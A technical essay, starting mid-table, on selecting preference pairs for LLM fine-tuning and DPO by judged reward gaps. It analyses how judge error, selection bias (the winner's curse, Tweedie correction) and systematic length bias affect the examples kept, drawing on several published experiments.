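| Llama's answers, chat | 31.5 | 35.1 | 36.4 | 32.3 |

BeeS beat training on the full dataset every time. The headline improvement is 3 to 8 points across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, but that range holds only if you take the larger of two win-rate gains for each model, with or without the length correction. Mistral gained 8.0 points with the correction and 1.8 without it, while the largest Qwen model gained 0.2 with it and 2.9 without it. Each result comes from a single training run tested on 805 questions, which gives a standard error of very roughly 1 to 2 points. The individual gains are uncertain, but their consistent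 direction is good evidence that most of the pairs weren't needed.

Pairs selected for wide margins under the reward model alone did less well. They always beat a random selection of the same size, which supports the idea that large gaps are better than average. But on the original UltraFeedback, they did slightly worse than the full set. The choice of scorer mattered even more in smaller tests with 2,000 pairs. On a dataset of summaries, the pairs with the widest margins under the small language model gave a win rate of 31%, compared with 47% for random pairs and 66% for the pairs with the widest margins under the reward model.

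These experiments also differ from CodecLM and Lion, where one judge supplies both the verdict and the size of the gap. UltraFeedback already came with labels, and Deng and colleagues used a different scorer to measure margins in the direction of those labels. A large positive margin therefore meant that a second judge strongly agreed with the original verdict, and a large negative one meant that it strongly disagreed. Part of the benefit in the table may come from this second opinion and not from the size of the gap.

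In the 2,000-pair test on UltraFeedback, students trained on the pairs with the most negative margins had a win rate of 26%, against 91% for those trained on the most positive. Yet the training loss fell about as quickly for both groups. Students evidently learn a clear preference easily whether or not it is right. If a wide judged gap reflects an equally clear difference in the text, reversed labels on such pairs would be rare, but students would learn them easily.

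Deng and colleagues also examined pairs chosen for the widest gap, where a reward model scored several answers to a prompt and the best and worst were paired. When they rescored these pairs with a second reward model that performs similarly on a standard benchmark, many looked ambiguous. They interpret this as redundancy in the data, and it also means that the width of a gap depends partly on the judge. The comparison doesn't show which reward model was right, but a wide gap from either one isn't proof of a clear difference between the answers.

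They didn't test the very widest gaps either. They removed outliers with extreme values before choosing the widest margins under a single scorer, and BeeS caps high margins so that anything above the cap counts no further.

### When wider gaps stop helping

A common way to make preference pairs is to sample several answers from the student, typically five per prompt, score them with a reward model and pair the best with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, widened the gap by drawing as many as 200 samples per prompt, because a larger sample contains more extreme scores. They tested four students, the base and chat versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and went up to 400 samples for the Llama chat model.

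None of the four improved steadily. The Llama chat model's length-controlled win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

To find out why, they took 200 answers per prompt and computed the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the scores. They picked the answers closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, plus the highest and the lowest. These seven answers allow 21 pairings, and they trained each student on each pairing, for a total of 84 models. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. With that pairing, the Llama chat model scored 48.18%, about 3 points more than with the usual method of pairing the best and worst of five answers. With μ + 2σ and μ + σ, a small gap between two good answers, it scored only 34.63%. No pairing left a student worse than before DPO.

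Their results for 400 samples show the pattern most clearly. These are length-controlled win rates for the Llama chat model:

| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | n/a |

Small gaps did badly, as expected if larger gaps are more reliable. When the highest-scoring answer was the chosen one, results leveled off as the gap grew, and rejecting an average answer worked almost as well as rejecting one at μ − 2σ. Results dropped sharply only when the rejected answer was the lowest-scoring one.

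The width of the gap can't easily explain that drop. If the scores follow a bell curve, as Xiao and colleagues assume, the highest and lowest of 400 lie about 3σ from the mean. The gap is then about 5σ whether the highest answer is paired with μ − 2σ or the lowest with μ + 2σ, yet the first pairing scored 49.1% and the second 39.4%. (A long lower tail would make the second gap somewhat wider.) Extreme chosen answers did little or no harm, so the extreme rejected ones seem to be the problem.

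### Why the lowest-scoring answers do harm

Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting. This fits the results, since pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gave the lowest training loss but not the best students. They also argue mathematically that a very wide reward gap saturates the DPO loss and leaves little to learn. But they put the reward model's scores into the DPO formula, which doesn't contain them. A pair with a very wide reward gap saturates the loss only once the student has learned to separate the two answers. That may happen quickly if the answers are very different, but a wide gap in scores doesn't guarantee it.

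Judge error is another possible explanation. The lowest of 400 scores is likely to contain an unusually large error, so some of these rejected answers may deserve higher scores. But the highest of 400 scores should contain a similar error in the other direction, and choosing that answer caused little harm. For judge error to be the explanation, it would have to be worse at the bottom of the scale, which is possible if, for example, a reward model gives very low scores to correct but terse answers.

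A third possibility is that the rejected answers were unnatural. Among 400 samples from a chat model, the worst may break off mid-sentence, repeat itself or switch language. The student could learn to avoid such answers from a crude cue, which would lower the training loss quickly but teach it little about the difference between a good answer and an ordinary one. This explains why only the rejected side matters and why a low loss goes with a weak student. It looks like the best of the three explanations, but Xiao and colleagues don't report what the lowest-scoring answers were like. Reading a sample of them and having people compare them with the chosen answers would help distinguish the judge's mistakes from badly written answers.

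Extreme pairs can be less useful even if the judge is perfect. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies pairs made from the best of N samples, assuming the judge never errs. As N grows, the gaps get wider, which makes each pair easier to learn from, but the pairs cover less of the range between good and bad answers. With 5 samples, there is only a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that the best answer comes from the top 5% of what the model can produce. With 200 samples, the best answer is almost certain to come from the top 5% and the worst from the bottom 5%, so the pairs rarely include an ordinary answer.

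They recommend a large N when labelled pairs are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. This may partly explain why more samples didn't help in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. But it can't explain the difference between rejecting the lowest answer and rejecting one at μ − 2σ, since both choices leave out the middle.

Xiao and colleagues therefore took the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of only five as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although for a normal distribution it averages about μ − 1.2σ. The difference probably matters little, because results are similar across this range. Under this rule, performance generally rose as they increased the number of samples from 5 to 200.

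The gains didn't extend to tests with answer keys. Increasing the number of samples from 5 to 200 left the Llama chat model's score unchanged at 61.4% on ARC, a set of science questions, and raised it from 76.9% to 77.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its score fell from 40.6% to 39.7% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. So the wider gaps led to answers that a language model rated higher, with little change in measured knowledge or reasoning.

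### When the judge and the student disagree

Another way to assess a gap is to check whether the student's probabilities already reflect it. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of margin. The *explicit margin* is the difference between the reward model's scores, which is the judged gap. The *implicit margin* is the difference between the rewards implied by the student's own probabilities. In the paper's experiments, the implicit margin is a multiple of the difference in average log-probability per token.

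Earlier researchers had recommended pairs with large explicit margins or pairs with small implicit margins, and the two rules often conflict. Huang and colleagues combined them by subtracting the size of the implicit margin from the size of the explicit one. A pair ranks high if the reward model gives its two responses very different scores and the student's implicit rewards for them are nearly equal.

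They tested these rules by keeping 40% of the pairs, about 24,000, and training chat models from the Llama and Gemma families on them. Selecting by large explicit margins alone worked better than keeping a random 40%, which is fairly direct evidence for a single-judge filter. The combined rule did best, beating random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

They ignore the direction of the implicit margin because of a case where the reward model was wrong. The prompt contained a passage about Zulu soldiers and a question about what they were called, with the instruction to reply "No answer" if the name wasn't in the passage. It wasn't, but the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points higher than "No answer". The student's probabilities favoured the correct reply by 5.5.

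Subtracting the student's signed margin from the reward model's gives this pair a score of 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, which makes it look like an excellent training example. Subtracting only the sizes of the margins, ignoring their signs, gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 recheck 1,000 highly ranked pairs from each version, and it agreed with the reward model's label more often on pairs from the version that ignored signs. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, but the result suggests that the judge's label is less reliable when the student strongly disagrees with it.

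This puts the two defences of the filter in conflict. The student has most to learn from pairs where it strongly prefers the wrong answer, provided the judge has correctly identified which answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that, with correct preferences, always training on the pair where the student is furthest from the target takes less than half as many steps as picking pairs at random. But these same pairs do the most damage if the judge is wrong, and a wide explicit margin doesn't show whether it is.

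Agreement between the reward model and the student doesn't prove that a preference is correct either. In another of their examples, the prompt quoted a passage describing Tabasco as a brand of hot sauce and asked for a 0 or 1 answer to whether Tabasco and hot sauce are the same. The reward model scored a "0" followed by an explanation 6.9 points higher than a bare "1", and the student's margin was 6.3 in the same direction. The question is ambiguous, so the explained answer may deserve to win. But both scorers may also have rated it higher because it was longer than the prompt required.

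BeeS and Huang and colleagues use the term "implicit margin" for different measurements, so their approaches may not conflict even though BeeS selects for large margins and Huang and colleagues select for small ones. BeeS takes its margin from a model already trained on some of the labels, and uses it as a second check on whether a label is right. Huang and colleagues take theirs from the student before training, as a measure of what it has yet to learn.

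### Moderate gaps, extreme gaps and teachers

The experiments support removing pairs with very small gaps, but not widening the gap without limit. Chen and colleagues found the smallest gaps least useful for images, and Xiao and colleagues found the same for text. Above that, the size of the gap makes little difference across a broad range. At very large gaps, the rejected answers may be misjudged or unnatural, and training can push the model too far. These results don't translate into a threshold on a ten-point scale, because they depend on how widely a given judge's scores vary.

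Small gaps also contain information that large ones lack. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained models on comparisons showing which of two preferences was stronger. The models wrote better answers when strong preferences appeared more often in the data, but were better at telling which of two answers the original scores favoured when every preference appeared equally often. A developer who wants a student to write well may accept this tradeoff, but one who also wants the student to judge close cases should keep some examples with small gaps.

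The first defence that also applies to teacher-student gaps is the simplest one, that small gaps are unreliable. If a judge scores the teacher's answer 7 and the student's 6.5, random error can reverse their order as easily as it can for any other half-point difference. A reversal matters most if the two answers become a preference pair, and does much less harm in supervised fine-tuning. If random error reversed a small gap, the true gap was probably small too, so the student would be copying an answer only slightly worse than its own. The main reason to drop small gaps in supervised fine-tuning is still that they waste the budget.

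The harm from extreme rejected answers also depends on the kind of training. Fine-tuning has no rejected answers, and Xiao and colleagues found little harm in extreme chosen ones, which is mildly reassuring for developers who fine-tune on a teacher's best answers. In DPO, the student's answer is normally a single sample, so it is seldom as bad as the worst of 400. But keeping only the prompts with the widest gaps out of 100,000 would select those where the student failed most oddly, which could bring back the same problem.

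The check that Huang and colleagues propose may work poorly in this setting. Because the student wrote one of the two answers, it will often assign a higher probability to that answer than to the teacher's. It would then be normal for the judge and student to disagree, even when the judge is right.

Systematic error is the greatest obstacle to applying these results. Two samples from one model tend to share its style, so much of the judge's bias cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The bias often remains in the gap between a teacher and a student because their styles differ. Experiments by Deng and colleagues offer weak evidence of this. Training on the examples with the widest margins under one reward model beat training on the full dataset when a single model had written all of the answers, but did worse when many models had. The shortfalls were only 0.7 and 2.4 points,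 and the two datasets also differed in how they were labelled.

The argument about noise doesn't apply to such errors, because it depends on large errors being rare. In the Everest example, a judge with no random error would still have scored the teacher's worse answer 3 points above the student's.

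## The case that the filter keeps the judge's mistakes

Suppose the teacher's answer is 2 points better on each of two prompts, but the judge is 1.5 points too generous to the teacher on one and 1.5 points too harsh on the other. The judged gaps are then 3.5 and 0.5, so a threshold of 3 keeps only the first example. The two errors cancelled out before filtering, but only the one in the teacher's favour remains afterwards.

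The same thing happens whenever developers select examples for wide judged gaps, and this is the basic objection to the filter. Random error is enough to cause it, even if the judge is unbiased, so for now let systematic error, B, be zero, which leaves G = D + E.

### Why the best-looking cases disappoint

Statisticians met this problem as early as 1886, when Francis Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* compared the heights of adult children with those of their parents. His later book, *Natural Inheritance*, gives the rule that sons differ from the average height in the same direction as their parent, but on average only a third as much. If a parent is 6 inches above average, the sons will average 2 inches above it, because some of what made the parent tall does not pass to them.

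A judged gap behaves in much the same way. If another, equally good judge scored the same two answers, the true gap would remain but the first judge's chance errors would not, so the new gap would usually be closer to the average. Following Galton, one can expect the true gap to lie a fixed fraction of the way from the pool's average to the judged gap. For heights that fraction was a third, and for judged gaps it is the reliability, in the simplest model.

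*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, that option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased when taken alone. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85.

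The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, but people can still overestimate a good choice. When the true values are 1 point apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and is too high by an average of 0.54. When they are 2 points apart, it belongs to the best option 92% of the time and is too high by 0.21. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, after a reader found an error in their simulation. The original paper had put the disappointment at only 0.22 and 0.05.

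Smith and Winkler consider choosing the best of several options, whereas a gap filter keeps every example whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold. Marks (2013) covers this second case in *The Satisficer's Curse* and finds that people systematically overvalue an uncertain prospect whenever they accept it because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold.

### How large the overstatement is

Suppose that true gaps in the pool follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The judge's errors follow another, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and have nothing to do with the true gaps. Judged gaps then follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, where

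s² = τ² + σ²

The threshold lies z standard deviations above the mean judged gap:

z = (θ − μ) / s

Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) for the height of the curve at z. The filter keeps a share 1 − Φ(z) of the pool. The kept examples lie, on average, λ standard deviations above the mean, where

λ = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

so their average judged gap is μ + sλ.

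The excess, sλ, comes partly from true gaps that are larger than average and partly from errors in the teacher's favour. For bell curves, the two contribute in proportion to their variances, τ² and σ². This gives

average true gap = μ + τ²λ/s

overstatement = σ²λ/s

The proportion that is real, τ²/s², is the reliability.

For a worked case, let the teacher be better by 1 point on average, with μ = 1 and τ = σ = 1.5. The reliability is then 0.5. These numbers are only illustrative. The error is larger than the 0.85 points from repeated scoring, to leave room for misreadings that a judge repeats. The table shows what happens at different thresholds (each figure is rounded separately):

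| Threshold | Share kept | Average judged gap | Average true gap | Overstatement | Teacher's answer worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 68% | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 11% |
| 3 | 17% | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1% |
| 5 | 3% | 5.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.1% |

At CodecLM's threshold of 3, more than a third of the average judged gap is error. Raising the threshold to 5 increases the overstatement. If σ were 0.85 instead of 1.5, the overstatement at a threshold of 3 would be about 0.7 points.

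Ranking examples and keeping the top ones has the same effect. If the 16,500 pairs that Lee and colleagues ranked were like the pool in the table, the scores would overstate the quality of the top 5,000 by 1.2 points and of the top 1,000 by 2.1 points. Keeping fewer of the top-ranked pairs increases the overstatement.

Yet the last column of the table improves from row to row. The teacher gives the worse answer on about 252 of 1,000 prompts, but only two of the 173 examples the filter keeps are wrong-sign. So the filter does collect errors in the teacher's favour, as its critics say, but it also removes nearly all the cases in which the teacher's answer was worse, as its defenders say.

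### Larger errors, fewer reversals

Both are true because a wider judged gap is evidence of both a larger true gap and a larger error. In the worked case, each extra point of judged gap comes with, on average, half a point more of each. When the judged gap is 3, the expected true gap is 2 and the expected error is 1. When the judged gap is 5, they are 3 and 2. True gaps vary around these averages with a standard deviation of about 1.06. The teacher's answer is worse only if the true gap is below zero, which is nearly two standard deviations below average when the judged gap is 3 and nearly three when it is 5. The chance of this falls from 3% to 0.2%, even though the expected error doubles.

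This holds even if true gaps don't follow a bell curve. A judged gap of 3 could mean that the teacher's answer is 2 points better and the judge's error is 1, or that it is 1 point worse and the error is 4. If the errors follow a bell curve with σ = 1.5, an error of 1 is about 28 times as likely as an error of 4. For a judged gap of 5, the same two true gaps require errors of 3 and 6, and the smaller error is about 400 times as likely. So whatever the developers believed about the two true gaps beforehand, the wider judged gap is stronger evidence for the one in which the teacher's answer is better.

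The argument works whenever the error is independent of the true gap and its distribution is *log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. The bell curve and the uniform distribution are both log-concave. Under these conditions, adding the same amount to a small and a large positive error never raises the larger one's likelihood relative to the smaller one's. A larger judged gap therefore never makes a wrong sign more likely, whatever the distribution of true gaps. The conclusion can fail if either condition does not hold.

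The judge's error rate also depends on which model it scores higher. In the worked case, the student wins by more than 3 points on about 3% of the prompts, and CodecLM would train on the student's own answers to these. The judge is wrong about roughly 10% of them, compared with 1% of the teacher's wins. The teacher usually gives the better answer, so a wide gap in the student's favour is more often a mistake. A developer would need a higher threshold for the student's wins to make them as reliable as the teacher's.

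Overstating the gap does not directly harm the student, because neither fine-tuning nor DPO uses the gap's size. It mostly misleads developers, who expect more improvement from the data than it can give. They may also pay for a stricter filter because the examples it keeps look better, even though part of the apparent improvement is error. A method that gave more weight to wider gaps would pass some of the overstatement on to the student. Deng and colleagues even welcome the favourable errors because they offset parameter shrinkage.

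### A student that has nearly caught up

The same filter does much less for a student that is nearly as good as its teacher. Let the average true gap be μ = 0.2, with a standard deviation of τ = 0.5, and leave the judge's error at σ = 1.5 and the threshold at 3. The reliability falls from 0.5 to 0.1:

| | Student well behind | Student nearly caught up |
|---|---|---|
| Share kept | 17% | 4% |
| Average judged gap | 4.1 | 3.6 |
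| Average true gap | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Overstatement | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Teacher's answer worse, whole pool | 25% | 34% |
| Teacher's answer worse, kept set | 1% | 13% |

The judged gaps look almost as good as before, but about 85% of their size is error. Almost no true gaps in this pool are close to 3 points, so an example passes the filter mainly because the judge made a large error. The developers also have to judge about 26 prompts for every example they keep, up from 6.

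Geneticists see this pattern in studies that test a very large number of genetic variants for a link to a disease. *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* notes that selection exaggerates effects most when a study has low statistical power and a very strict significance threshold. A variant with a small effect passes only if chance has made the effect look large. Similarly, a teacher's remaining advantages over a good student are small, and they pass a strict filter only if the judge's errors make them look large.

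A loop such as Lion's, which trains the student and then measures the gaps again, moves from the left column of the table towards the right as the student improves. If the threshold stays fixed, the judged gaps of the kept examples contain more error and less true gap with each round. The developers might not notice, because the average judged gap of the kept examples is always above the threshold.

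A stricter threshold does little to fix this. For the student that has nearly caught up, lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 would keep eight times as many examples, and their average true gap would fall only from 0.5 to 0.4. Both figures are higher than the pool's average of 0.2, so the filter still helps a little. But a threshold of 3 makes sense only if training on an example costs far more than having the teacher answer and the judge score another prompt.

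If the judge's error were smaller, with σ at 0.85, the filter would keep only 0.2% of this pool, and the kept examples would have an average true gap of 1.0. The kept set would be better but tiny, and seeing so few examples pass would at least warn a developer that little was left to learn.

### Correcting a gap from the histogram

Developers know the judged gaps but not μ or τ, so they cannot simply apply the formulas above. *Tweedie's formula* avoids this difficulty. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, presents it as a simple correction for the largest few of many estimates, which are likely to be substantially too high, and traces its first publication to 1956. Applied to a judged gap g, it is

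expected true gap = g + σ² × (slope of log p at g)

Here p(g) is the density of judged gaps, roughly the height of their histogram at g. The formula assumes that the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and does not depend on the true gap, but it assumes nothing about how the true gaps are distributed. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* applies the formula to genetic studies and calls the lack of this last assumption amazing.

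Suppose the histogram falls by half with each additional point around a judged gap of 4. The slope of log p is then −0.69. With σ = 1.5, the correction is 2.25 × −0.69, or about −1.6, so the expected true gap is 2.4. The correction is downward because smaller gaps are more common than larger ones, so a judged gap of 4 is more likely to be a smaller gap that was overestimated than a larger one that was underestimated. Where the histogram is flat, the two are equally likely and the correction is zero.

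For a bell-shaped pool, the slope of log p is −(g − μ)/s², and Tweedie's formula gives the same answer as Galton's fraction. The formula is useful when the pool has a different shape. For example, a student might match its teacher on most prompts and fall far behind on a few, which would put a second hump in the histogram.

The developers still need to know σ. If they estimated it at 0.85 from repeated scoring, the correction in the example would shrink from 1.6 points to 0.5, because it depends on σ². They would conclude that the true gap was about 3.5, when it might be 2.4. The slope is also hardest to measure among the widest gaps, which the filter selects, because there are few examples there. The formula also cannot detect systematic error, because it assumes that the errors average zero.

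Correcting the gaps may not change which examples pass. If σ is the same for every prompt and the errors are bell-shaped, a larger judged gap always has a larger expected true gap, so the ranking stays the same. The developers learn only how large the true gaps in the kept set are likely to be.

The ranking does change when the judge is more accurate on some kinds of prompt than on others. In a pool with μ = 1 and τ = 1.5, suppose the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on mathematics and 2.5 on requests for advice. A judged gap of 4 on a mathematics prompt corresponds to an expected true gap of 3.7, while a judged gap of 5 on a request for advice corresponds to only 2.1. A filter with a single threshold ranks these two in the wrong order, and in general it fills the kept set with examples from the subjects the judge scores least accurately. Smith and Winkler's remedy, shrinking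 each estimate towards what was expected beforehand and then choosing, would correct the order.

### When a few judgements are badly wrong

All of these results assume that the judge's errors become rapidly less common as they get larger, as in a bell curve. But a judge can also fail outright by mixing up the two answers, reading a score from the wrong line of its own output, or missing the instruction that decides which answer is better, as the reward model did in the Zulu example. Even if such failures are rare, the filter concentrates them in the data it keeps.

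Suppose the judge badly misjudges 200 prompts out of 10,000. If these errors are as likely to favour the student as the teacher, about 100 of them produce a wide gap in the teacher's favour and pass the filter. Of the other 9,800 prompts, 5%, or 490, pass. The badly misjudged prompts were 2% of the pool, but they make up 100 of the 590 kept examples, or 17%.

Raising the threshold can increase the share of gross errors in the kept set. If only 1% of the ordinary prompts pass, 98 of them remain. Nearly all 100 gross errors may still pass because they are so large, and they would then make up about half of the kept set.

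Only some badly misjudged examples are wrong-sign. After a gross error, the score is almost unrelated to the true gap, so the teacher's answer is worse than the student's about as often as it is in the whole pool. For the student that has nearly caught up, that is 34% of the time. If gross errors were 17% of the kept set, about 6% of the set would be wrong-sign because of them, in addition to the wrong-sign examples that ordinary error causes.

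Gross errors also break the rule that wider gaps are safer. The next table returns to the student that has nearly caught up and gives 2% of the prompts an error with a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1.5. It shows how often the teacher's answer is worse at a given judged gap:

| Judged gap | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error only | 16% | 11% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| With 2% gross errors | 16% | 13% | 14% | 24% | 29% |

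When the judge sometimes makes gross errors, the chance of a wrong sign first falls and then rises as the judged gap grows. A gap of 4 usually comes from ordinary error plus some real difference. A gap of 8 is almost impossible under ordinary error in this pool, so it nearly always comes from a gross error. The earlier guarantee does not apply here because a mixture of small and occasional huge errors is not log-concave.

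Tweedie's formula fails in the same place. Gross errors give the histogram a long, nearly flat tail, and the formula makes only a small correction where the histogram is flat. For a judged gap of 8 in this pool, a developer who used σ = 1.5 would estimate a true gap of 7.3, but the expected true gap is about 0.3.

The rise is steep here because the student has little left to learn. If the teacher were often 6 or 8 points better, most judged gaps of that size would be real, and the same 2% of gross errors would do much less damage. A high threshold is therefore safest early in training, when wide gaps are common. An upper limit on the judged gap might help later, although it would also drop the few prompts where the student still fails completely.

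### The same curse in self-improvement loops

To test the selection model, researchers need a second measurement that wasn't used in the selection. Hu and Tang (2026) had one for a related kind of filter in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The winner's curse is an older name for this effect and comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

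In their loops, a language model rewrites its own instructions for up to 20 rounds. Each round, the loop gives the model its current instructions and four questions it got wrong, and the model writes four new versions. The loop scores every version on a small set of *selection items*, questions with known answers, and adopts the best version if it scores higher than the current one. Hu and Tang call this rule *greedy* acceptance. They also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used for selection.

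Their main study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Hu and Tang fixed the design and hypotheses in writing before the runs began. There were three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They ran each loop eight times with 16, 64 or 256 selection items. The table shows how far the final score on the selection items exceeded accuracy on the 600 separate questions, and how much that accuracy really improved. All figures are percentage points:

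| Model and task | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This excess is the error in the final score, whereas overstatement is the error in the gain, which also depends on any error in the starting instructions' score. Both have the same cause, and more measurement reduces the excess.

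The loops on TREC made large real gains even with 16 items, so selecting on noisy scores worked there, though the scores overstated the gains. On Banking77, scores on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points, but real accuracy did not improve. A developer who saw only the selection scores could not have known whether real accuracy had improved.

The study's counterpart to a wrong-sign example is an adopted version that lowers accuracy. With 16 items, the greedy loops adopted 69 new versions, and 19 of them lowered accuracy on the separate questions. Thirteen of those lowered it by at least 1.8 points, about the standard error of that measurement. In other runs, where Hu and Tang measured every proposal, between 61% and 96% of the versions written after the first round failed to improve on the current one. Selection therefore seems to have removed most of the bad changes, as the normal model predicts,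 but more than a quarter of the adopted changes still lowered accuracy.

Hu and Tang compared the observed overstatement with estimates from a normal model much like the one above, extended to cover errors that the four versions share. They took the spread of true effects from earlier pilot runs. For versions adopted in the first round, the model gave an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 items, and the observed average was 9.1. The modelled and observed averages were 3.8 and 3.2 with 64 items, and 1.3 and 0.1 with 256. Agreement was much worse in individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, the model gave 7.0 points and the observed overstatement was 12.9, although only four versions were adopted there. The normal model looks useful for estimating the average error of a large kept set, but less useful for any one subject within it.

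They also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from instructions that were already good. With 16 items, the measured gains over the first four runs on each task averaged 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and stayed the same on Banking77. This is much like the case of a student that has nearly caught up with its teacher, because when few real improvements are left to find, nearly all of the measured improvement is error.

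If noise lets harmful changes through, a stricter rule for accepting them ought to help. Hu and Tang tried several:

- A significance test adopted a new version only if its advantage was unlikely to be luck.
- A "Bayes gate" shrank the measured gains using the pilot data, and adopted a version only if its expected true gain was still positive.
- Select-then-confirm chose the best version on half of the items and required it to win on the other half too.

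None of these rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these two rules may have been no worse, and the comparison could easily have missed an improvement from the Bayes gate of less than about 3 points. The significance test clearly did badly on TREC, where it lost 7.4 points of real gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. It adopted only three new versions in 16 runs, because a test on 16 questions can seldom distinguish a real improvement from luck.

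Hu and Tang suggest another reason why greedy acceptance was hard to beat. Once a loop adopts a version with a lucky score, later versions have to beat that score on the same questions, so the luck raises the threshold for adoption. Consistent with this, later adoptions with 16 items were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in a model that assumes fresh questions every round. Hu and Tang did not isolate this mechanism, so it remains a plausible explanation.

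Some of this applies to gap filters. Both methods keep items whose noisy scores exceed a threshold, so both should overestimate how good the kept items are, especially when real differences are small. In both, a higher threshold also rejects real improvements along with false ones.

The result about acceptance rules is harder to apply to gap filters. An instruction-editing loop adopts one version at a time and measures the next against it, whereas a gap filter compares each example with a fixed threshold. An example that passes by luck doesn't make it harder for the next one to pass, so a gap filter lacks the extra protection that greedy acceptance may have had. A gap filter also keeps thousands of examples, so losing many good ones does little harm if others like them remain. A stricter rule might therefore work better for filtering data than it did for editing instructions, though the study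 did not test this.

The errors also differ. Hu and Tang's scores came from answer keys, and their noise came mainly from using so few questions, so adding questions removed most of it. Repeated scoring removes less of a judge's error. In the worked case with σ = 1.5, suppose that variation between scoring runs has a standard deviation of 0.85 points, and that the rest of the error comes from misreadings the judge makes in every run. Averaging five runs would then reduce the overstatement only from 1.6 points to 1.3.

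## Whether judges' errors are random or systematic

So far, the selection model has covered only random error, which repeated scoring can reduce. No amount of repeated scoring would remove the length bias in the Everest example, so the filter's value depends partly on how much of a real judge's error is systematic.

### How a bias tilts the kept set

Let L be how much more of an overrated feature the teacher's answer has than the student's, for example how much longer it is. Measure L in standard deviations from its average in the pool, and assume that it has nothing to do with quality or with random error. The systematic error is then

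B = βL

where β is the number of points the judge awards for each standard deviation of L. In the normal selection model, the variance of the judged gaps gains a third part:

s² = τ² + β² + σ²

The covariance of L with the judged gap is β, so L rises on average by β/s² for each extra point of judged gap. The kept examples have an average judged gap sλ above the pool's. Multiplying the two gives the tilt of the kept set:

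rise in average L = βλ/s

If the student is well behind, with μ = 1, τ = σ = 1.5 and β = 0.75, then s = 2.25, and a threshold of 3 keeps 19% of the pool, with λ = 1.44. The tilt is 0.75 × 1.44 / 2.25, or 0.48 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the length differences were 150 words, the teacher's average lead in length would be 72 words greater in the kept set than in the pool, even though the bias accounts for only a ninth of the variance in judged gaps.

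Now let the developers average so many judgements that no random error remains (a generous assumption, since repeated misreadings would remain):

| | With random error | Without it, same threshold | Without it, same share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Share kept | 19% | 12% | 19% |
| Average true gap | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Overstatement | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Teacher's answer worse | 2% | almost never | almost never |
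| Tilt (standard deviations of L) | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

Averaging greatly reduces the overstatement and nearly eliminates wrong-sign examples, but it increases the tilt. Random error lets some examples through regardless of their quality or length, which weakens the effect of both on selection. Without that error, the filter selects more strongly for everything the judge consistently rewards.

Repeated scoring can still help. Selection raises the average true gap by τ²λ/s and the average L by βλ/s, so each point of real improvement adds β/τ² of tilt, which is a third of a standard deviation here. Averaging scores doesn't change this ratio, because the ratio doesn't depend on random error. But developers who average their scores could keep more of the pool (34%) by lowering the threshold to about 1.7, with the same true gap (2.4) and the same tilt (0.48) as before.

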